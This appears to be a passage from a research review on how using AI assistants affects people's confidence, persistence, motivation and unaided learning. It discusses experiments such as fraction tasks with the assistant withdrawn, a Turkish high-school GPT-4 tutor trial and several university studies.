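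*Delegating Before Learning* (2026) argues that when people succeed using AI, they gain confidence in the tool rather than in themselves. For example, a student might have AI write an email and get a friendly reply. The argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that trust rose while confidence fell.

It is still unclear whether succeeding with AI builds people's confidence to work without it. The professionals who developed their own ideas with AI ended up about as confident as those who wrote alone. Both experiences may have built confidence equally. Or neither may have changed it much, because the tasks resembled the professionals' daily work, and people learn little about themselves from succeeding at something familiar. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right.

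Writers also need to know that they have succeeded. Park and colleagues graded the essays after people had finished, so participants rated their confidence without knowing how good their essays were. In a proper test, researchers would give people a task they doubt they can do, help some of them succeed with AI, and tell them they succeeded. The researchers would then ask whether participants feel more able to do the next task alone than they did at the start. They should also observe what participants do, since *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)* found that people persisted less at fraction problems once the AI was gone.

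The kind of help would matter in such a test. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, had 401 people write about things they were grateful for. The AI asked some of them questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and suggested the next words to others. People felt more strongly that the text was their own when the AI only asked questions, although they found the suggested words easier to use and sometimes overlooked the questions. Feeling that a text is your own is different from self-efficacy, but *Delegating Before Learning* cites earlier work in which students became more confident in their own writing after support that guided them without writing for them.

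Another unknown is whether AI affects confidence differently from a human helper. Fisman and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, registered a trial that could help answer this. They planned to assign 22 class sections at Boston University, with about 400 students in total, to work with AI, with another person or under a control condition, on two days in April 2026. Each condition would have only about seven sections, and because classmates tend to resemble one another, the results would be less precise than if students were assigned individually. The registry entry still lists the trial as in development and gives no results. It names "self-perceived competence" as the main outcome but doesn't give the wording of the question. The result could depend heavily on whether students think they are rating what they can do alone.

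## Experiments on persistence, effort and interest in the task

If using AI makes people less confident, Bandura's theory predicts that they will try less hard and give up sooner the next time they have to work alone. To test this, some researchers let people use AI, then take it away and count how often people give up. Others ask people how bored they are by the next task, or see whether they will volunteer ideas of their own.

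### Fraction problems after the AI is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Brian Christian and three colleagues report three experiments in which they took the AI away. They recruited 1,222 Americans through Prolific. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which took about 13 minutes. The early problems needed one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and later ones needed up to three. Participants could skip any problem, and those who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution.

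The researchers randomly gave 191 participants an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a panel beside the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. Participants knew from the instructions that they would have to do some problems without it, but not which ones. The other 163 worked alone throughout.

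People solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group while they had the assistant, but solved fewer and skipped more after they lost it. The table shows the averages for the last three problems in each experiment, when neither group had help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
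| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

### Weaker participants in the first experiment

The first experiment almost certainly exaggerates the effect. To limit the study to people who could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They also excluded anyone who failed an attention check. But people in the AI group could pass the fractions test by copying answers. As a result, 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) were excluded, but only six of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

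This imbalance could explain most of the gap in solved problems. If the AI group had the same share of people who would have failed on their own as the control group, there would have been about 50 of them, and about 44 would have remained among the 185 people analysed. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems and everyone else did as well as the control group, the AI group would have solved 56% of the problems without any effect from using AI, close to the 57% that the researchers found. If the 44 solved a fifth of the problems, the AI group would have solved 61%, which would still account for about three-quarters of the gap.

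Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment, which had 667 participants. Everyone first did three one-step problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them. This time the excluded shares were similar in the AI group (11.7%) and the control group (12.9%). The researchers also gave the control group a panel showing worked solutions to the three opening problems, and removed it when they removed the AI, so both groups saw their screen change before the final test.

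In the second experiment, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving about one fewer problem for every five or six people. The gap remained among people who had solved all three opening problems. The AI group also skipped about one more problem for every 11 people, but this could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from slightly fewer skips than in the control group to almost twice as many. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people do worse on their own after using AI, but weak evidence that they give up more.

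The third experiment provides clearer evidence of giving up. In it, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. They answered one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. In the final part, the 85 people analysed in the AI group skipped about 20 questions in total, while the 83 in the control group skipped two or three. Some of these skips may have been careless clicks, because Liu and colleagues also counted an answer as a skip if it took under five seconds, which is too short to read the texts.

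Because skips were so rare, a few people could greatly affect a group's skip rate. When the researchers left out the two lowest scorers in the AI group as a check, the group's skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, still reliably higher than the control group's 1%.

### Asking for answers or hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had mainly used the assistant. The table shows how they did on the last three problems.

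| Use of the AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm while asking for hints does not. The 37 people who ignored the AI worked through the problems alone, just like the control group, but solved 89% of the final problems instead of 77%, which suggests that the groups did differ. The AI can hardly have caused this gap, since these people didn't use it. They were probably keener on fractions or better at them, which would mean that the people who asked for answers were, on average, less keen or less able.

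All the groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups started with similar skill and motivation. But each of those problems needed only one step, so the results are weak evidence of who would keep working on a three-step problem. The researchers also say the comparison is not necessarily causal.

*Designing Against Deskilling* comes closer to a causal test. Its participants also practised fractions with an AI assistant before taking a test without it. The assistant explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only when asked. Between problems, randomly chosen participants saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. Someone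 who would otherwise have solved half the test problems would solve about 60%.

This result supports the idea that asking for fewer answers leaves people better able to work alone. But the feedback also prompted participants to think about how well they understood the method, which may have helped them directly. The researchers also tested a reward of 10 points for each correct answer that participants worked out alone or with general guidance, and only 1 point for each correct answer that the AI supplied in full. They found no evidence that the reward changed how often participants asked for answers or how well they did on the test.

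### What a skipped problem measures

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount however many problems they solved. The researchers see this as a strength because nobody had to fear a wrong answer, so they treat a skip as a decision not to try. But fixed pay made skipping the quickest way to earn the money. An analyst who may have to explain to a manager why the hard part of a claims report is missing will probably try harder. Paying for correct answers might have reduced or removed the difference between the groups.

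People may also skip a problem because they can't do it. In both fraction experiments, the first of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated an earlier one. The first time, people in the control group either worked out that 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12 and that the answer is 11/20, or made a mistake and saw the solution. People in the AI group may only have copied "11/20". The control group therefore had more useful practice, which probably made the problem easier for them the second time. The AI group's lack of practice may explain part of the difference in skipping, even if people's attitude to hard work did not change.

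Liu and colleagues gave the final test only once, immediately after removing the AI. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing it, but annoyance would probably fade sooner than the effects of a lack of practice, which would last at least until they practised. Repeating the test a day later would help to distinguish between these two explanations for the results.

The experiments also did not measure self-efficacy. The instructions and test materials in the appendices contain no question about how confident people were that they could solve the problems alone, so we don't know whether those who skipped problems expected to fail or just didn't want to make the effort.

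### Two explanations for giving up

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI may change people's sense of how long a task should take. If an assistant solves fraction problems in seconds, spending two minutes on one with pen and paper starts to feel like hard work. They compare this to how people get used to good fortune and stop noticing it. The more tasks people hand to AI, the harder working alone would feel, and the more tempting it would be to hand over the next task.

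The experiments also suggest that people who always have help never find out what they can do alone. An analyst who has never written a report without AI doesn't know whether being stuck for an hour is a normal part of the work or a sign that they can't do it, so they may give up just before they would have succeeded.

Some evidence suggests that using AI once makes people more likely to use it again. In one study in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, researchers randomly assigned people to do two short tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks would be faster without it.

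In another study in the same paper, some participants predicted how long short tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, on a scale from 1 to 7. Other participants then did the tasks.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time working alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time working with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort working alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort working with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

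People were good at judging how long they would take alone, but they expected AI to be about twice as fast as it was and working alone to be harder than it was. On the easiest tasks, using AI took about ten seconds longer than working alone, partly because people had to write a request.

These predictions fit Liu and colleagues' first explanation reasonably well. People can know that a report takes them eight hours and still feel that it should take two. The predictions alone don't show that using AI caused the mistakes. But people assigned to start with AI were less likely to see that easy tasks are faster without it, so using AI seems to make the mistake about time worse.

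There is less support for the idea that people give up because they don't know their own ability. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people underestimated their test scores by about as much whether they had practised with or without AI. An assistant that simply gives answers might have a bigger effect than the one in that experiment, which left more of the work to the user. The explanation also requires AI users to underrate themselves, but people who don't know their ability may instead overrate it and keep trying for longer. The professionals who copied AI text did report lower self-efficacy than those who wrote alone, but that experiment did not measure whether they gave up sooner.

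Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing Liu and colleagues' experiment. Some participants could have an assistant that takes a minute to answer, which would make working alone seem less slow without teaching them more about their own ability. Others could have a fast assistant but learn how many of the final problems people with their opening score usually solve. Less skipping with the slow assistant would support the explanation about time, while less skipping with the extra information would support the one about self-knowledge. To rule out a lack of practice, the final task would have to use different skills from the first.

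### Boredom on the next task

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues gave participants a different second task. In their four experiments, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, more than 3,500 people did office work such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes how some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second without it, while others did both alone. The researchers asked participants about boredom, sense of control and intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake).

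In a summary for managers, published in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, the researchers report that when people moved from working with AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. People who worked alone on both tasks stayed about the same. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the changes, because the second task was different from the first and people were reporting how they felt, not how well they had done.

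The size of these changes doesn't show whether AI users ended up less motivated than people who worked alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI users rate their motivation at 5.0 out of 7 while using AI and 4.45 on the next task, an 11% fall. If people who work alone rate theirs at 4.45 on both tasks, AI raised motivation on the first task and didn't lower it on the second. If people who work alone rate theirs at 5.0 on both, AI lowered motivation on the second task.

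*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students enjoyed learning about an unfamiliar topic more when they had access to AI, and Noy and Zhang's professionals enjoyed their writing task more with ChatGPT. Part of the 11% fall may therefore be a return to normal. But the professionals who copied AI text were less satisfied with their second task than people who had written alone both times, which suggests that an easy first task can also make the next one less satisfying than it would have been.

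Wu and Liu's team argue that AI takes over the most demanding and interesting parts of a task, so people feel less in control and less involved. Participants did feel less in control while using AI, but they regained that feeling when they went back to working alone, which is also when they became more bored. A loss of control therefore can't directly explain the boredom. The contrast between the tasks fits better, since people who have just produced a polished email in a minute with AI may find it slow and dull to write the next text from scratch. Grace Liu and her colleagues suggest a similar explanation for fraction problems.

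The team advises managers to schedule demanding work without AI early in the day and AI-assisted work later. If the contrast causes the boredom, this order should help, because people would move from slow work to fast work. But the article also recommends following AI-assisted tasks with solo creative work, and motivation fell after this kind of switch. The team hopes that more interesting work would prevent the drop. An analyst could try both orders for a few weeks and see which makes the unaided reports easier to start.

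Bored people may still work hard, especially if they are paid to. Only an experiment that records both feelings and behaviour can show whether an 11% fall in motivation makes anyone give up.

### When people think AI had the ideas

Participants in all these experiments either used AI themselves or worked alone. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested whether believing that AI did the creative part of a job has an effect on its own. They surveyed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands from nationally representative panels.

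Participants read that many people drink too little water and that they would help choose a slogan for a health campaign. They rated how meaningful the task was to them from 1 to 7, judged three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness, and then rated the task again. Everyone judged the same slogans, but a random half read that a marketing professional had written them, and the other half read that AI-powered marketing software had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own, and the researchers used this as their measure of effort.

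The AI label made the task feel less meaningful by about 0.07 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on the scale. The researchers could detect this effect only when they combined the samples from the two countries. At least in the Netherlands, judging the slogans made the task feel less meaningful by more than the AI label did. Dutch participants who believed a professional had written the slogans found the task almost half a point less meaningful after judging them than before.

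The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of participants suggested a slogan, and the AI label lowered the chance of doing so by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13% of that rate. Most of this came from the Dutch sample, where the fall was between 4 and 5 points. In the American sample it was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. The difference between the countries could be due to chance, because the American estimate has a margin of error of more than 5 points either way.

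Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people see less point in contributing when AI has already done the creative work. Participants who saw the AI label rated the same slogans as slightly less creative and persuasive, and had less trust in the software's ability to write a good one. These lower opinions should have made a human suggestion seem more useful, yet fewer people offered one. The experiment can't show why. People may have felt that the campaign was no longer theirs, worried about AI replacing workers, or just found the task less interesting.

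The results show that crediting AI with earlier work can make the next person slightly less willing to add to it. They don't show that using AI makes people less willing to contribute, because, as Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* points out, nobody in the experiment used AI. For example, if a manager says that AI wrote the first three recommendations in a report, the analyst may be a little less likely to suggest a fourth. However, an analyst whose job is to make recommendations has stronger reasons to offer one than someone asked for an optional slogan for a stranger's campaign.

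### A typing task with the opposite result

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that people worked harder after seeing an AI label. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the other half learned it was by ChatGPT. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes (up to six) they would spend copying out text, to read the ending.

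Readers who saw the story labeled as ChatGPT's thought less of it than other readers did, but they spent about as long reading and were willing to pay and work about as much for the ending. Participants from either group who were willing to work for at least a minute read the ending and then copied text for one minute. Those who had seen the AI label copied 19.4% more words than those who hadn't.

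The two experiments measured different kinds of effort. Nikolova and colleagues counted how many people volunteered a new idea for a campaign after AI had apparently supplied some. Abel and Johnson measured how fast people typed during a minute of work they had agreed to do. People may feel that their ideas are no longer needed once AI has provided some, but that gives them no reason to type more slowly. An analyst who sees an AI's list of explanations for a rise in claims could therefore suggest fewer of their own and still format tables as quickly as before.

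Abel and Johnson's typing result is also weaker evidence about the label's effect. Only people willing to work for the ending did the typing, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Someone who will work to read the end of a story by ChatGPT may be unusually hard-working or interested in AI. Abel and Johnson measured typing mainly to check that readers in the AI group weren't secretly less satisfied with the story, and did not treat it as a main result.

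## Trials in schools and universities

In most of the experiments so far, people used AI for less than an hour, and any test without it came immediately afterwards. Students use AI over many lessons and then sit exams where they can't use it. Trials in schools and universities can show whether the short-run effects last, and whether students who feel more capable can do more on their own.

These trials measure up to three outcomes: grades on work done with AI, such as an essay written with ChatGPT; skill without AI, such as the mark in a supervised exam; and students' beliefs about that skill.

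### Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of an AI tutor with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The lessons took place in the autumn term of 2023, and the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session the teacher went over a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

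The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only their books and notes. A second group also had a chat window running GPT-4, much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had the same window and model, but with different hidden instructions, known as a prompt.

The ordinary version's prompt contained the problem and directions for GPT-4 to help the student solve it and carefully follow the student's instructions. Students who asked for the answer usually got one. The tutor version's prompt also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, written by the school's teachers, with advice on how to respond to each. Its directions were to ask students for their work so far, start with the smallest useful hint and never give the full solution, even if a student told GPT-4 to ignore its instructions.

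One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The ordinary version would typically work through it and give the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. If a student hadn't started, the tutor version would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student then said the slope was 2, it would point out that they had to rearrange the equation first, which gives a slope of 2/3.

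The table shows average scores. For the AI groups, it adds the estimated effect of each version to the control group's average.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better than the control group in practice, but scored 5.4 points lower in the exam. That is 17% of the control group's score, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Estimates of the loss from other versions of the analysis ranged from 3.5 to 6.9 points, so its size is less certain than its existence. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

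Copying seems to explain the loss better than the chatbot's mistakes do. Bastani and colleagues asked the ordinary version the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", ten times for each problem, and it was right only 51% of the time. If its wrong methods had misled students, those students should have done especially badly on exam problems matching the ones it got wrong. The researchers found no evidence of this, although the mistakes did lower practice scores. Students apparently copied the answers without learning the method, right or wrong.

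The tutor version had the correct answers and gave hints instead of revealing them, so the trial can't fully separate the value of accuracy from the value of hints. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right without a teacher's help. Students who copied from them would score higher on the practice problems than the Turkish students did, but would get no more experience solving problems themselves.

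After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot gave about the same ratings as the control group, although they had done worse. Those who had used the tutor version rated their performance higher than the control group rated its own, although the two groups' scores were about the same. Both chatbot groups were therefore overconfident about their exam performance relative to the control group, but the ratings don't show whether they were overconfident in absolute terms, because an answer such as "Above Average" doesn't correspond to any particular score.

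The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have AI's help. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot offered about 2.2 minutes more than the control group, and those who had practised with the tutor version offered 3.7 minutes more. Their greater willingness to give up time could be a sign of dependence, or just good judgement, since both versions had raised their practice scores.

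### One week later and 45 days later

The Turkish trial lasted a term, but students took each exam right after practicing for it. The trial therefore shows that the effect can occur in real lessons, but not how long it lasts. Two other trials tested students after a longer gap and got opposite results.

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in the spring of 2025. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use any AI tool and gave each of them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. About two-thirds of this group used it. All the students then took a five-question test without help, and returned about a week later for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help.

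Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead of the control group's 49.5%. Both gaps are about 0.27 standard deviations. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, although the difference in overall quality could be due to chance. Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating, because the AI group was 12.6 points more likely to break the rules during it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

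In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation. He randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT, with GPT-4, and half to avoid AI tools. Forty-five days later, he invited them all to a session without telling them it was a test. The 43 ChatGPT users who came answered an average of 57.5% of the 20 questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the 42 students from the other group. The difference is 0.68 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 1.12.

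Study time is the most likely reason the results differ. Students in the Middlebury laboratory had little else to do, and those with and without AI spent about the same time on the task. Those with AI spent less of that time drafting and more of it reading and searching. Barcaui's students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on the assignment, while the others spent 5.8. When he compared students who had studied for the same amount of time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5.

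That adjustment is only a rough guide, because a student who has ChatGPT and still works for five hours is probably more diligent than one who works for five hours without it. But Contractor and Reyes make a similar point about their own result, which measures learning per hour. They note that outside a laboratory, many students use AI to save time. A student who learns 10% more per hour but studies for half as long will learn less overall.

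Barcaui's trial also has weaknesses that could make the loss look larger or smaller than it was. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided AI, and 35 of the 120 students didn't take the test. He assigned each student one topic but tested them on all the topics, so some questions depended on what they already knew or had picked up from classmates' presentations. He also didn't test the students at the start of the 45 days. The paper's forgetting curves are drawn as if both groups began at 100%, so they can't show whether the ChatGPT users forgot more or had learned less.

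How students used AI mattered at Middlebury too. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify AI users by their chat logs. It classed 49% as working with AI, for example by asking it to explain a concept, and 32% as having AI do the work. Among students who had AI do the work, AI access raised scores on the first essay by 0.54 standard deviations, but they had no advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. Those who had worked with AI gained almost nothing on the first essay and perhaps 0.22 standard deviations on the second, though the second gain could be due to chance. Students chose how to use AI, so some of this contrast may reflect differences between the students themselves.

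The Middlebury students showed no sign of overconfidence. Before the first test, both groups rated their knowledge of the topic at just under 5 out of 10, up from about 1.5 at the start, even though the AI group had learned more. When students later estimated their scores, both groups guessed about 37%, far below the real average of 51%.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. Students who had been allowed to use it credited it with 3.8 points, close to the measured effect of 5.1, while those who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have added 25. Someone who has never studied with AI may therefore give it far too much credit for a classmate's success.

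### A course that lasted a term

Students who use AI for months could become dependent on it or learn to use it better. Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield (2025), in *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, followed two sections of an antitrust economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for a semester. The same instructor taught both on the same days, with the same slides, homework and exams. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI if they disclosed it, and spent half of the first lecture learning how to brainstorm, revise and summarise with it. The 28 in the morning section were not supposed to use AI and had an equally long session on other ways to study. The course did not require students to use a particular model.

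Both sections took two midterm exams on paper, without notes or technology. The AI section scored about 5 points higher out of 100 on the first and 1 point higher on the second. Adjusted for earlier grades and background, its scores were about 2 points higher on the first and 2 points lower on the second. All four differences could be due to chance. With so few students, the margin of error was about 5 points, so an effect as large as the one in Turkey could have gone undetected. Homework marks were high in both sections, partly because students in both could use AI at home regardless of policy.

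The sections differed more in how students worked. Students in the AI section did considerably better on questions the instructor asked during lectures, and reported coming to class more often. They also reported making less effort and studying for fewer hours outside class. If they did study less and still got similar exam results, they learned more efficiently. However, Rojas and colleagues let the afternoon section use AI because it had usually done slightly worse, rather than choosing a section at random. The morning section also had twice the share of transfer students.

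At the end of term, the AI section rated AI as more helpful to their confidence in the subject, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The question was about AI's effect on confidence in the students' other courses, not how confident they were, so a student could answer that AI helps a great deal and still dread an exam without it. Students may also have given more favorable answers about AI to an instructor who had encouraged them to use it.

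Other long-running studies provide only a little evidence about the effects of AI help. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. In one group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each student's next problem, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the trial shows the value of well-chosen problems, not of AI help.

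*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review, found no reliable relationship between how long students used AI and its effect on their learning. That gives some reason to take the shorter trials seriously, but it is weak evidence that a year of use has the same effect as a week, because the studies also differed in their tasks, tests and students.

Evidence from ordinary homework is less reassuring. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam performance. The losses were concentrated among students who did their homework unusually quickly and well, which suggests that AI had done it for them. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought these students were the strongest in the class.

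### Answers, hints and delayed help

Contractor and Reyes compared 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the student, and gains from designs in which it acted as a coach. This agrees with the short fraction experiments, where people who asked for hints did better alone than people who asked for answers. But the 13 experiments differ in subject, age group and what they compared AI with, so the pattern doesn't prove that hints caused the gains.

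The Turkish trial is the best direct comparison, because similar students used the same model on the same problems. Hints prevented the loss, but students learned no more from them than from their books. Newer tutors may do better. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a 2025 trial that compared Google's LearnLM model with human tutors and prewritten hints among 165 students aged 13 to 15. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before students saw them, and approved 76.4% with few or no changes. LearnLM helped students correct mistakes as well as the human tutors did, and its students did better on the harder topics that followed, with a success rate of 66%.

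In a maths experiment from the University of Toronto and the Wharton School, released in August 2026, students who made a mistake could see a worked example or, in the AI group, work through the problem with a tutor called Numi. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the researchers think Numi helped because it took students through their own mistakes one step at a time. A student can skim a worked example without finding out what went wrong. If the researchers are right, the important difference is between help that makes students do the next step and help that lets them skip it, whether or not it comes from AI.

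Universities can also change how students use an assistant without changing the assistant itself. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* reports an experiment in Chile in which structured prompts, sent by email and through the course website, helped students learn more with an AI assistant they already had. Such guidance costs little, and students can still ask for the answer when a deadline is close, which the Turkish tutor did not allow.

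A teacher might instead make students start alone and bring in AI later. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected this to work best. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text before a 25-question test, taken without help. One group had only the text. A second also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. The tutor was based on GPT-4 and drew its answers from the course material.

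Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two AI groups just missed statistical significance, so it's safer to conclude that the delay didn't help than that it did harm.

The chat records may explain this result. Students who had the tutor from the start read for almost six minutes before asking anything, and then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. They may have saved up questions while they read, and then had less time to reread the text. A delay might work better for problems that students can attempt alone than for a text they are trying to understand.

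Bandura's therapists withdrew their help from frightened clients gradually, which is also different from delaying it. None of the trials with chatbots and tutors described here reduced help in stages. Some stopped it all at once before a test, and others left it in place for a term. To test gradual withdrawal, researchers could phase out hints for some classes and keep them for others until the day before the exam. If Bandura was right about help, the students whose hints were phased out should be more confident in the exam, even if both groups learned the same amount.

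### When confidence and learning part

Li, Liu and Dong (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence-supported programming education*, measured self-efficacy more directly than the other trials did. They studied 55 physics education students at a Chinese university who knew basic Python but had never used its Turtle library, which draws shapes. The students had two hours to learn it and write five practice programs. One group could consult only a chatbot running GPT-3.5, and the other could use anything else on the internet. Li and colleagues formed the groups to have similar Python test scores.

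Everyone then answered a questionnaire on programming self-efficacy before writing two harder programs in 40 minutes without outside help. The AI group's practice programs had scored 21.1 out of 24 on average, compared with 17.8 for the others. In the unaided test, the groups scored almost the same, 17.8 and 17.6. The AI group's test programs were tidier but had more logic errors and more often missed a requirement.

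On a five-point scale, the AI group's belief that they could handle complex programming tasks rose from 2.73 to 3.39, while the other group's rose from 2.56 to 2.81. The AI group gained more confidence but did no better on complex tasks in the test that followed. They had copied code about twice as often as the other group and written it themselves less than half as often. Students who have watched five programs run correctly may not notice how little of the code they wrote.

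Li and colleagues also report that AI improved self-regulation, the part of the scale about managing one's own work, but their figures don't support this. The AI group already scored higher before the experiment, and both groups' averages barely changed. Students' ratings of their own independence and persistence rose slightly in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. The fraction experiments measured persistence by counting how often people gave up once the AI was gone, but none of the trials in this section did.

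Motivation doesn't necessarily rise with better marks either. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned university students in a laboratory to groups that, according to the University of Warwick's summary, had support from AI, a human expert, a checklist tool or nothing. ChatGPT improved performance on the task, but the researchers found no such benefit for intrinsic motivation, for what students knew afterwards or for their ability to apply it elsewhere. They call the habit of relying on AI to plan the work and check one's understanding "metacognitive laziness". A student with this habit would have trouble judging their own skill, because they would have stopped checking it.

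Students may also separate what they can do with AI from what they can do alone. *Does Access to Generative AI for Learning Change High School Students' Academic Self-Concept?* (2026), a conference paper, reports a survey in which 7,509 students in Mexico rated their ability in maths and writing, once without AI and once with it. With AI, they rated themselves higher relative to their classmates and to their other subjects, but expected to do worse in the future. They thought AI made them more able only in maths, and better at learning new material only in writing.

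Students who used AI more for a subject reported a bigger boost from it, but this is a correlation, and students who find AI helpful will use it more. The "with AI" ratings are also closer to AI self-efficacy than to confidence in unaided work. The lower expectations for the future are harder to explain, though students may have been thinking of exams without AI, or of classmates who would also have it.

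The table shows the three outcomes for the trials that compared students with and without AI, or with different access to it.

| Trial | Work done with AI | Later work without AI | Belief about oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Better | Worse | No different |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor version | Much better | No different | Higher |
| Contractor and Reyes | No reliable difference in the essay | Better | No different |
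| Barcaui | Not graded | Worse | Not measured |
| Rojas and colleagues | Similar homework marks | No reliable difference | Only AI's effect on confidence measured |
| Li and colleagues | Better | Same total, weaker logic | Higher for complex tasks |
| Fischer and colleagues, tutor throughout | Not graded | Better | Higher |
| Fischer and colleagues, tutor after ten minutes | Not graded | No reliable difference | Higher |

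Confidence and unaided skill rose together only among the Berlin students who had the tutor throughout, and even that match may be a coincidence. Fischer and colleagues paid students for accurately estimating how many questions they had got right. Both AI groups raised their estimates by about 0.2 standard deviations, although one had gained much more skill than the other. Students seem to have raised their estimates because they had a tutor, whether or not it had helped them.

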